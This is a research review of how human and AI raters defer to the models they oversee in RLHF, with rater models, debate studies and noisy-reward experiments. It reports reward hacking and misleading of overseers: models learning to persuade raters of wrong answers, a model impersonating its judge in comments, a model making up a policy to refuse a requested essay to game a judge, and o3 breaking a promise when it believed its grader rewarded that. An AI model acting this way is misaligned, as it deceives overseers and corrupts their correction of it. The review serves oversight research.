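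The 88 raters who could say which side had used the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, so the gap may only show that people were readier to find fault with the side they had rejected. Raters whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. This is also only a correlation, but asking raters to name the evidence for their choice would be easy to try.

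Liu and colleagues found an even larger difference by speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so the same gap could appear if the two stories where the truthful side spoke first were easier than the two where it spoke second.

Carro and colleagues' results are compatible with Liu and colleagues'. Raters who hear both sides are much harder to talk out of a correct opinion than raters who hear one, but how each side presents its case still affects them. If only the false side used such rhetoric, an 8.6-point loss would cancel most of the 10-point gain from debate, although this comparison is rough because the tasks are so different. If both sides used it equally well, the effects might cancel out on average, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. For deference to the overseen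 model, the worst case is probably one where the model argues more skilfully for its own opinion than against it, because raters who respond to skill will then side with the model without knowing which side it is on.

### Weaker AI models as judges

Human raters are expensive, so companies may prefer a smaller or older model as the judge of a debate. Carro and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges had more knowledge of the questions than people did, so they had less to gain from debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the judge is weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments.

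Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debate as a source of reward labels. A stronger model solved a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then marked the answer right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

The critic improved the labels for three of the five pairs of models. In those pairs, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and it rejected right answers about as often as before. A copy of the overseen model can therefore catch some of that model's mistakes, at least where answers can be checked. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. On 94–99% of items, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who saw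 the full debate, so a company that only wants a label could stop after one critique.

Better labels help training only if they stay accurate while the model learns from them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found that a weak judge's verdicts stayed accurate for longer with a critic than without one, provided that the critic's responses had a length limit.

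In the other two pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges also did less checking of their own. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, one judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of those from consultancies. With a critic present, this fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this looks very much like deference to the critic. Human raters might well do the same if they come to think of the critic as the reliable side. A company could check by planting mistaken critiques of answers it knows to be right.

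## How much deference corrupts the training signal?

A company might find that its raters defer on a third of items but not know whether this matters for training. There seem to be no published experiments that vary how much human raters defer and then train a model on their labels. The best substitute is a simple model of a rater, combined with experiments on other kinds of label error. The rater model is illustrative, and its numbers aren't estimates for any real company.

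### A rater who sometimes checks

Suppose the model being trained is right with probability m. The rater accepts its answer unchecked with probability d. Otherwise the rater checks the answer and judges it correctly with probability h, which is the same for right and wrong answers.

A rater who defers gives a correct label whenever the model is right, so

label accuracy = dm + (1 − d)h

The rater can only catch an error by checking, so

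error-catch rate = (1 − d)h

The table uses m = 0.9 and h = 0.75:

| Share of items accepted unchecked (d) | Label accuracy | Errors caught | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 96.4% |
| 0.2 | 78% | 60% | 94.7% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 92.6% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 15% | 91.0% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 90.0% |

Raising d by 0.1 changes label accuracy by 0.1 × (m − h) and the error-catch rate by −0.1 × h. So whenever the model is more accurate than the rater, more deference makes the labels more accurate, but the rater catches fewer errors. The same thing happened in the earlier example of 100 answers, and the formulas show that it wasn't specific to those numbers.

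Accuracy rises because a rater who defers rejects fewer right answers. Out of 100 answers, a rater who checks every one rejects 22.5 right answers and accepts 2.5 wrong ones. At d = 0.5, the rater rejects about 11 right answers and accepts about 6 wrong ones. Label accuracy counts both mistakes equally, so it improves because the total falls.

Label accuracy can be a badly misleading guide to how useful labels are for training. A rater who accepts everything gives the most accurate labels in the table, but the model learns nothing from them. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward counts only relative to the group's average. A group therefore gives no training signal if all its responses get the same reward, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks.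 The labels at d = 0 are wrong a quarter of the time, but they still reward right answers more often than wrong ones.

Rejections are equally informative at any level of deference below 1, because raters reject only answers they have checked. In this example, a rejected answer is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 10% for the model's answers in general. More deference makes rejections rarer and acceptances less informative.

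### When extra raters stop helping

A majority vote among many independent raters will catch a wrong answer only if each rater is more likely than not to reject it. This requires (1 − d)h > 0.5, so voting fails on wrong answers once

d > 1 − 1/(2h)

For raters whose checks are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time, the training signal is corrupted when the share of items on which they defer exceeds 0.17, 0.33 and 0.44, respectively. Deferring on half of the items would corrupt the signal even if the raters were very good checkers.

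Past the threshold, adding raters makes the majority catch fewer of the model's errors. With nine independent raters and h = 0.75, the majority catches 95% of errors if the raters check everything. If each defers on half of the items, the majority catches 22%, fewer than the 37.5% that one such rater would catch alone.

Voting also removes the apparent benefit of deference. With m = 0.9, the majority's label accuracy falls from 95% to 92% as d goes from 0 to 0.5, although each individual's accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%. A company that evaluated its raters one at a time could therefore encourage deference that makes its final labels less accurate. (These figures assume unrelated mistakes, and raters who defer on the same items count as far fewer independent raters.)

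### How many more labels it takes

A company doesn't have to take a majority vote. It can also compare how often raters accept different responses. In the model, raters accept right answers with probability d + (1 − d)h and wrong answers with probability d + (1 − d)(1 − h). The gap between these is

(1 − d)(2h − 1)

If checks are better than chance, the gap shrinks as d rises but stays positive until d reaches 1. With enough labels, the company could still tell right answers from wrong ones.

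It may need a lot of them. Write a and b for the two acceptance probabilities. The number of labels needed to measure the gap with a given relative precision is proportional to

[a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

With h = 0.75, this is 1.5 when raters always check, 5.5 at d = 0.5 and 17.5 at d = 0.8. The company therefore needs about 3.7 times as many labels if raters defer on half of the items and about 12 times as many if they defer on 80%.

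Theoretical work on noisy rewards calls the same gap Youden's index, or J. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied training with a checker that randomly accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. In their mathematical model of GRPO, training improves the language model if J is positive, stalls if J is zero, and makes the model worse if J is negative. Lowering J while keeping it positive only slows learning, so training takes roughly twice as many steps with J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker. They also corrupted the rewards of a small model that was learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

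By this reasoning, raising d from 0 to 0.5 should about double the number of training steps, since it halves the gap. That sounds manageable, but there are two reasons to think it is too optimistic for deferential raters:

- The result applies to training without a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Most RLHF uses such a penalty, and Gupta and Joshi explain that the final accuracy then depends on J too, so longer training may never make up the difference.
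- Wrongly accepting answers does more damage than wrongly rejecting them, even at the same J. In one of the Python experiments, with J = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Deference produces wrong acceptances. At d = 0.5, the rater in the example accepts 62.5% of wrong answers and rejects only 12.5% of right ones.

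The gap was about 0.2 in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, where people accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones. The simple model reproduces both figures with d = 0.45 and h = 0.68. Other combinations fit equally well if people deferred more on wrong answers than on right ones, so the value of d here isn't a measurement of how often they deferred.

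### When the signal reverses

If raters do defer more on wrong answers, the gap can become negative, and training will then reward the model for being wrong. Write d_right and d_wrong for the two rates of deference. Raters reject wrong answers less often than right ones if

(1 − d_wrong)h < (1 − d_right)(1 − h)

If raters defer on 40% of right answers and their checks are 75% accurate, the training signal reverses only when they defer on more than 80% of wrong answers. This threshold is 60% if their checks are 60% accurate, and 93% if their checks are 90% accurate. Reversal therefore requires a large difference in deference between right and wrong answers, unless the raters' checks are barely better than chance.

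This kind of difference can arise even if raters are not drawn to wrong answers as such. Suppose half of the questions are hard, raters defer on 90% of the hard ones and 10% of the easy ones, and 80% of the model's errors are on hard questions. Average deference is 50%, but with m = 0.9, raters defer on 47% of right answers and 74% of wrong ones. They catch 19.5% of the errors, compared with 37.5% if they deferred on half of both right and wrong answers, and the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.06.

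Deference might harm training less than that gap suggests, because GRPO and reward models compare responses to the same prompt. The gap is 0.05 within the hard questions and 0.45 within the easy ones. Both are positive, so neither comparison rewards errors. But on the hard questions, where the model most needs correcting, the company would need about 25 times as many labels as it would without deference.

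The signal reverses within a prompt only if raters favour a wrong response over a right one to the same question. This could happen if the wrong response is longer or more confident, or if raters know which answer the model believes.

Suppose the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question but sometimes gives the right one. A rater has seen a critique or suggested label that reveals the model's usual answer. When this rater defers, they accept the usual answer and reject the right one, because it contradicts the model. The gap between right and wrong responses is then

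(1 − d)(2h − 1) − d

This becomes negative once d exceeds 1 − 1/(2h), the same threshold as for majority voting. With h = 0.75, that requires deference on just over a third of the items, rather than on more than 80% of wrong answers.

The same threshold applies to pairwise choices. Suppose a rater who defers always picks the response the model prefers. When the model prefers the worse response, a rater then picks the better one with probability (1 − d)h. If that probability is below 0.5, a reward model that fits these choices will score the worse response higher. More labels from the same raters would only reinforce the error.

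### Leniency and belief in graded labels

The difference between accepting too much and adopting the model's beliefs is easiest to see with numerical ratings. Suppose a rater's label is a mixture of their own score and the model's:

label = (1 − w) × human score + w × model score

Here w is the weight of advice.

If the model scores every response 2 points too high, each label rises by 2w, but the differences between responses stay the same. Uniform leniency therefore does not harm training that relies on comparisons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant.

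Now suppose the rater alone would give two responses 6 and 7, but the model prefers the first and gives them 9 and 6. The labels become 6 + 3w and 7 − w, so the ranking reverses once w exceeds 0.25. In general, if the rater's scores differ by g and the model's differ by k in the opposite direction, the ranking reverses at

w = g / (g + k)

The average weight of 0.39 from laboratory studies would be more than enough to reverse this pair. Close pairs are the easiest to reverse, because when g is small, even a slight model preference can outweigh the rater's.

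*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) supports part of this. It tests reward models trained on graded ratings from a public dataset with different kinds of error added. Shifting the ratings systematically hardly affected the results. Random errors did more harm, but the harm grew gradually as more labels were corrupted. A reward model with a quarter of its labels corrupted still did about as well as one trained on the original labels, while one trained entirely on random labels did about as well as chance. The experiments don't cover ratings that follow another model's beliefs.

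Leniency also becomes harmful if it isn't uniform. If one rater defers to a lenient model with w = 0.5 and another works alone, the responses the first rater scores gain a point over those the second scores. A model may also be lenient only towards its own writing, which matters if the company compares the model's responses with those of a different model or a person.

Training can amplify a small bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider raters who would otherwise be evenly split but choose one kind of response 53% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives that kind of response an advantage of ln(0.53 / 0.47) = 0.12. Under ideal training with a penalty of strength λ, the odds of the model producing it rise by a factor of exp(0.12 / λ). If λ is 0.1, the factor is 3.3, so a 53 to 47 preference among raters becomes roughly a 77 to 23 split in the model's responses.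 Their example is about raters under stress and uses illustrative values, but the same arithmetic would apply to a shared tendency to agree with the model.

Shapira and colleagues found evidence of such a bias in practice, although it concerns agreement with the user's beliefs and not the model's. For each question in which the user states a false belief, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses then made agreement with the false belief more common on those questions and less common on the others.

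### Random errors in training experiments

Most experiments on faulty rewards use mathematics or code, where researchers know the right answers, and corrupt an automatic check instead of studying people. They are useful here because deference could behave like random or systematic error, which have very different effects.

Language models can often learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. With no rewards reversed, it reached 76%. But this tolerance varies, and a different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed.

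Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors directly. They define an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the response is right, and as systematic if it depends on something else about the question or response. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced errors into a perfect checker:

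- Random errors delayed training but had little effect on the final result.
- Systematically rejecting some right answers usually had the same effect. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese.
- When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with it, and its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with a perfect checker.
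- When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the model learned to write code and invent its output. Its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Another of their checkers accepted wrong answers that were near enough to the right one, which makes it closer to a rater who lets plausible answers through. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly everything, and the model stopped improving. The initial error rate was a poor guide to the damage. A stricter version, which accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

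In these terms, the constant d in the simple model is random error, which should mostly slow training down. Deference that depends on how a response looks, or on what the model being trained believes, is systematic error. Human raters are less predictable than a keyword check, which should make them harder to exploit. Gupta and Joshi report that when a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

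### Errors that match the model's own

In the closest analogue to deference that follows the model's beliefs, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained a mathematics model with an answer key of its own wrong answers, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The model got a reward for repeating its mistake and nothing for the right answer, as it would from raters who accepted its usual answer and rejected anything else.

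Earlier researchers had trained models on wrong answers and found that it did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were right. When they removed these and trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, accuracy was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than with training on correct answers. The model did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box.

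During training, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong answer key than from the correct one, because it already tended to give the wrong key's answers. It also explored fewer alternatives. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A company watching only the reward would think training was going unusually well.

They also varied the share of wrong answers in the key. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. They found no level below which the errors were harmless. If raters always defer to a model that is right 90% of the time, 10% of the approved answers are wrong, so the comparison suggests a small loss in average accuracy. But the loss would probably fall mainly on questions the model already gets wrong, and the raters would not have corrected any of those answers.

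Methods for correcting noisy rewards didn't help, even when Zhu and Kang gave one of them the true error rates. These methods assume that errors are equally likely on every question, which wasn't true here. The problem also occurs in real data. Zhu and Kang found and corrected mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset used to train models to write database queries. Models trained on the corrected version were 6 to 12 points more accurate.

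Random errors can do more damage than systematic ones. An answer key of random numbers did even more damage than the model's own mistakes and pushed the model below its original accuracy. Such a key rewards the right answer only by accident, whereas randomly reversing 40% of rewards still leaves right answers earning more on average than wrong ones. The most important factor seems to be whether right responses still earn more than the wrong ones the model is likely to give.

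### Errors in human preference data

Experiments on preference labels are closer to ordinary RLHF. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between responses, after swapping some of the choices at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses in a small reward model, and a larger model required 33%. But swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy, the usual test of a reward model, by only 0.9 percentage points.

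Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. Swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the training signal when Wu swapped those for the closest pairs of responses, but left it largely intact when Wu swapped those for the clearest pairs. Deference may therefore be especially damaging, since raters are presumably most willing to follow the model when they can hardly tell two responses apart.

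Wu then used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. When half of the labels were swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the scores the models gave them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

If raters working alone would disagree with the model on 30% of pairs, and they defer to it on half of those, deference changes 15% of the labels. That is about the level at which the smaller reward model's signal halved. But some of the changes would be corrections, because the model is sometimes right, so the same number of random swaps probably overstates the harm. Random swaps could also understate it if deference mostly changes labels on close pairs.

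Wu's percentages also describe errors added to a dataset that already contained many. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. This estimate depends heavily on what counts as the true preference, but it does mean the uncorrupted dataset isn't a clean baseline.

### When the label is entirely the model's opinion

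At w = 1, the rater adds nothing, so the model in effect grades itself. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* with two models, one writing short stories and the other planning alignment experiments. A stronger AI stood in for the human expert. Each model first trained on grades from a copy of itself that followed the same grading instructions as the expert.

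The expert's scores rose at first but fell within a few hundred steps, even as the model's own grades kept improving. Compared with training on the expert's grades, stopping at the best point gave 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for experiment plans. So a model's grades of its own work have some value as a training signal, perhaps because judging an answer is easier than writing one. But finding the best point to stop required the expert.

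When Ye and Benton repeatedly retrained the grader on fresh written assessments from the expert, they matched the full improvement with a third as many expert grades for the stories and a tenth as many for the plans. If feedback from human experts works similarly, a company may not need every label to be independent.

Egashira and colleagues also tested occasional independent checks by a perfect checker. Using it on one step in ten was enough to get training moving again after near misses had stalled it. When the faulty checker had caused training to collapse, they needed the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases, the model kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers.

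Which items these checks cover may matter as much as how many. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model used its own most common answers as the answer key. True labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.

### Why no level of deference is safe for everyone

The thresholds in the simple model depend on assumptions that real rating work is unlikely to satisfy.

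One assumption is that raters check right and wrong answers equally well. If their checks are correct on 85% of right answers but only 40% of wrong ones, a majority vote will miss most errors even if nobody defers. For majority voting, h should therefore be the raters' accuracy on wrong answers, which may be much lower than their average accuracy.

Another assumption is that d and h are the same for every item. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that error rates in preference data vary between comparisons, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* predicts more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The average level of deference can therefore look acceptable even when deference on some kinds of question is well past the threshold.

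The rates also change as the model improves. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, an AI checker without access to the right answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. If people follow the same pattern, the same level of deference could be tolerable at the start of training but too high by the end.

The harm also depends on how the labels are used. With h = 0.75, a majority vote is on the verge of failing on the model's errors when raters defer on a third of the items. A company that trains on individual accept-or-reject labels might only have to buy about twice as many labels to make up for the same deference, provided that raters don't favour the answers the model treats as correct.

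A company can avoid relying on these assumptions by measuring how often its raters accept right and wrong responses to the same prompts. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates for automatic checkers, using the model's own outputs from the start and end of training. The same measurement would work for human raters, but only where the company has gold labels.

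## Does training on deferential labels teach a model to win deference?

The calculations in the previous section kept the rate of deference fixed while the model trained. But how often raters defer depends partly on what the model writes, which training changes. If a confident tone makes raters check less, confident answers earn more reward, and the model will produce more of them. This doesn't require the model to intend it, because training reinforces whatever raises acceptance, even if it makes the answers no more correct.

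### When deference pays better than accuracy

The simple rater model gives a rough idea of how strong this incentive could be. In the same notation as before (d for the share accepted unchecked, h for the rater's accuracy when checking and m for the model's accuracy), the share of answers the rater accepts is

d + (1 − d)(mh + (1 − m)(1 − h))

With m = 0.9, h = 0.75 and d = 0.2, the rater accepts 76% of answers. If training halves the model's error rate, from 10% to 5%, acceptance rises to 78%. If training instead changes the writing so that the rater leaves another 10% of answers unchecked, acceptance rises to 79%. The second change increases the model's reward more, although it doesn't improve any of the answers.

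As raters defer more, a model gains relatively more from winning further deference than from making fewer errors. At d = 0.8, halving the error rate adds only half a percentage point, but another 10% of unchecked answers still adds 3 points.

These figures don't show which change is easier to learn. If the model can find the right answers, training will probably make it more accurate too. If the questions are too hard for it, or the reward is no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, training may improve only how it presents its answers.

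### Confident wording and missed errors

Two older experiments with human raters are relevant here, both using models much weaker than today's. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors in the answers. For comparison, the researchers annotated a sample themselves.

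| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in assertive answers, which had the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive answers, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The researchers' figures come from about 50 to 60 answers per style, and the researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, but the difference is large.

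Assertiveness also correlated with the overall quality scores (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores would probably learn to reward it. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, wrote more assertively than other models with similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence because the models differed in other ways.

### Raters before and after RLHF

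In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of training directly by having people judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF, without telling them which version had written each output. On a reading task, 35 freelancers saw the model's answer and argument and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. On a programming task, 10 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. People earned more for correct judgments.

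The reading model trained with two reward models, one based on human judgments of arguments on the same task and the other on users' general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. There weren't enough human ratings for programming, so the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
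|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness improved little or not at all. The last column covers only questions that both versions got wrong. The reading questions had two options, so both versions must have defended the same wrong answer, and only the argument had changed. Raters went from catching more than half of these errors to about a third, so a majority vote would approve most of them.

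Raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. Some of the trained model's wrong programs still passed every test that raters wrote. This isn't deference in the strict sense, because the raters checked the programs but missed the errors. In the reading task, one rater accepted an answer because of statistics that the model had made up, which is closer to deference. In the simple rater model, missing errors despite checking lowers h on wrong answers and trusting the model's claims raises d, so raters catch fewer errors in both cases.

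### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) argues that faults in the training code caused much of this result. In the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages. The trained model therefore had little chance of being right, and the reward could only reflect how plausible an argument sounded.

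Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the human study or the task-specific version. For programming, they found less severe cuts, including a limit on program length that may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

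The finding that people accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but whether ordinary RLHF produces such models is in doubt. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately. Either way, a reward model without access to the passage resembles a rater who can't check the answer and goes by how it sounds. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the loop is strong when labels contain almost no information about correctness, and may be weak or absent when they contain plenty. This is an inference from one task, and most real labels presumably lie in between.

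Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems, but with feedback from users rather than paid raters. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, and empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims all became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks. These figures describe the responses, so they don't show whether evaluators missed more errors.

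### What training does to an AI judge

More recent experiments use AI judges, so they are not evidence about people. But an AI judge can stay the same throughout training, so any change in how well it judges must come from what the model writes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. In the baseline, the reward for an answer was the share of eight judge votes that were for "correct". The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising.

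The model had learned to include comments that impersonated the judge. These appeared in about 90% of its answers less than a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge hadn't changed, but the model's writing led it to check less. If a person became more deferential to the model, their evaluations might become shorter and more superficial in much the same way.

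With debate, a second copy of the model criticised each answer and got a higher reward when the judge rejected it. This kept the judge accurate for longer, and the model's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for training with an answer key. Avoiding the later fall in accuracy matters more than the 2-point gain, because a company without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

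The critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every case, so the judge was deferring to the critic instead. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this. Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, and the model learned to exploit that judge faster than in the baseline. If human raters behaved the same way, this would be a problem for ordinary RLHF, where most labels are choices between two responses.

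Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether a more careful judge solves the problem. They treated the large model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and used their scores as rewards. When the smaller judges scored answers without reasoning first, the models trained on those scores got almost perfect marks from the judges but eventually did worse by the gold standard. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

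When the small judges had learned to reason like the large one, the gold-standard scores rose as well. But the outputs of one successful model relied on a trick. When asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, for example, it refused, made up a policy against writing such texts, and added a note that the refusal was correct. The researchers found the same trick in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It still worked on the large judge after they rewrote the judge's instructions to target it. A different judge, GPT-4.1, preferred this model's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

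A person who had asked for an essay would hardly accept this, so human raters don't share this particular weakness. But the experiment shows that a second, stronger AI judge is a poor replacement for gold labels, because the same trick can work on it. A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training also poorly predicted how training would turn out. Two of the small judges started with almost equal agreement (0.90 and 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the gold-standard scores eventually fell with one and rose with the other. Human raters who pass a qualification test may likewise do much worse at judging outputs from a model trained on their ratings.

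### Models that side with their grader

Besides a few persuasive habits, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this strategy in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training.

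They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other's described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a coding task only by using it.

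| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | When the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose on average during training, although the increase was uncertain in some sets. Its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions simply absorbed the documents better.

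The grader in these documents was a program. If a model with this tendency knew that its answers would be graded by a person with ten minutes and no way to check them, the same tendency would lead it to give answers that look right to that person. The experiment didn't test this.

### Measuring the loop from one version to the next

In human data, the loop would appear as over-reliance on wrong answers that grows from one version of a model to the next, while the raters and questions stay the same. A company with stored versions of its model could measure this as follows:

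1. Take three or four versions from one training run, including one from before RLHF.
2. Have every version answer a large set of two-option questions that weren't used in training. The gold labels should come from experts who haven't seen any AI's answers.
3. Keep the questions that every version gets wrong, and mix in enough that every version gets right for errors to be about as common as in ordinary work.
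4. Assign each rater a random version for each question, without naming it. No rater sees the same question twice, since they might judge it better the second time.
5. Have a blind group from the same pool answer the questions without seeing any model's answer.
6. For each version, calculate how much more often raters choose the wrong option than the blind group does.

Suppose that blind raters choose the wrong option 35% of the time, and that raters who read answers from three successive versions of the model choose it 45%, 52% and 60% of the time. Over-reliance, measured as the increase over the blind rate, has grown from 10 to 25 percentage points, even though all three versions defended the same wrong answers. If raters accept right answers about as often as before, the newer versions have become better at hiding errors in particular. If raters also accept right answers more often, they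 have probably become more willing to accept any answer.

Wen and colleagues' experiment is close to this design but compares only two versions of each model. Their effects were large enough to detect with about 65 ratings of wrong answers per version. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% would take about 390 ratings per version if the ratings were independent. Ratings of the same question aren't independent, so a study with three ratings per question would need somewhat more than 130 questions. Questions that every version gets wrong will also be scarcer than questions that a single version gets wrong.

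Companies release model versions months apart, and raters may change in the meantime. To separate changes in the raters from changes in the model's writing, a company could include some of the oldest version's wrong answers in every later round. If raters accept more of these old answers than they used to, the raters have changed. If they accept more of the new version's wrong answers than of the old version's in the same round, the difference comes from the writing.

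Even a clear rise in over-reliance wouldn't prove that deferential labels caused it, because RLHF might make a model more persuasive with any labels. To test this, the company would need to train two copies of the same model, one on labels from raters who saw an AI's verdict and one on labels from raters who didn't. If over-reliance grows faster with the first copy, deferential labels are the likely cause.

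### What could weaken the loop

Fresh expert judgments can catch the problem early. In some of the experiments with AI graders described earlier, Ye and Benton collected 100 new expert grades after every 50 training steps and stopped training when the grades began to fall, because a model that had learned to exploit its grader was hard to correct. Graders that learned from the expert's full written assessments were also more robust than those that learned only from the scores. However, the expert was an AI, and a human expert would help only if they noticed what the raters miss. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check outputs can be misled in the same way as raters.

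When a program can check the answers, training doesn't reward the model for winning deference, because a persuasive wrong answer gets no reward. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness, the outputs became more accurate, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. But companies mainly need human raters for tasks that a program can't check. Adding checkable tasks to the training might encourage honest habits that carry over to those tasks. Højmark and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because a model that adapts to its grader could give accurate answers when a program grades it and still try to persuade when a person does.

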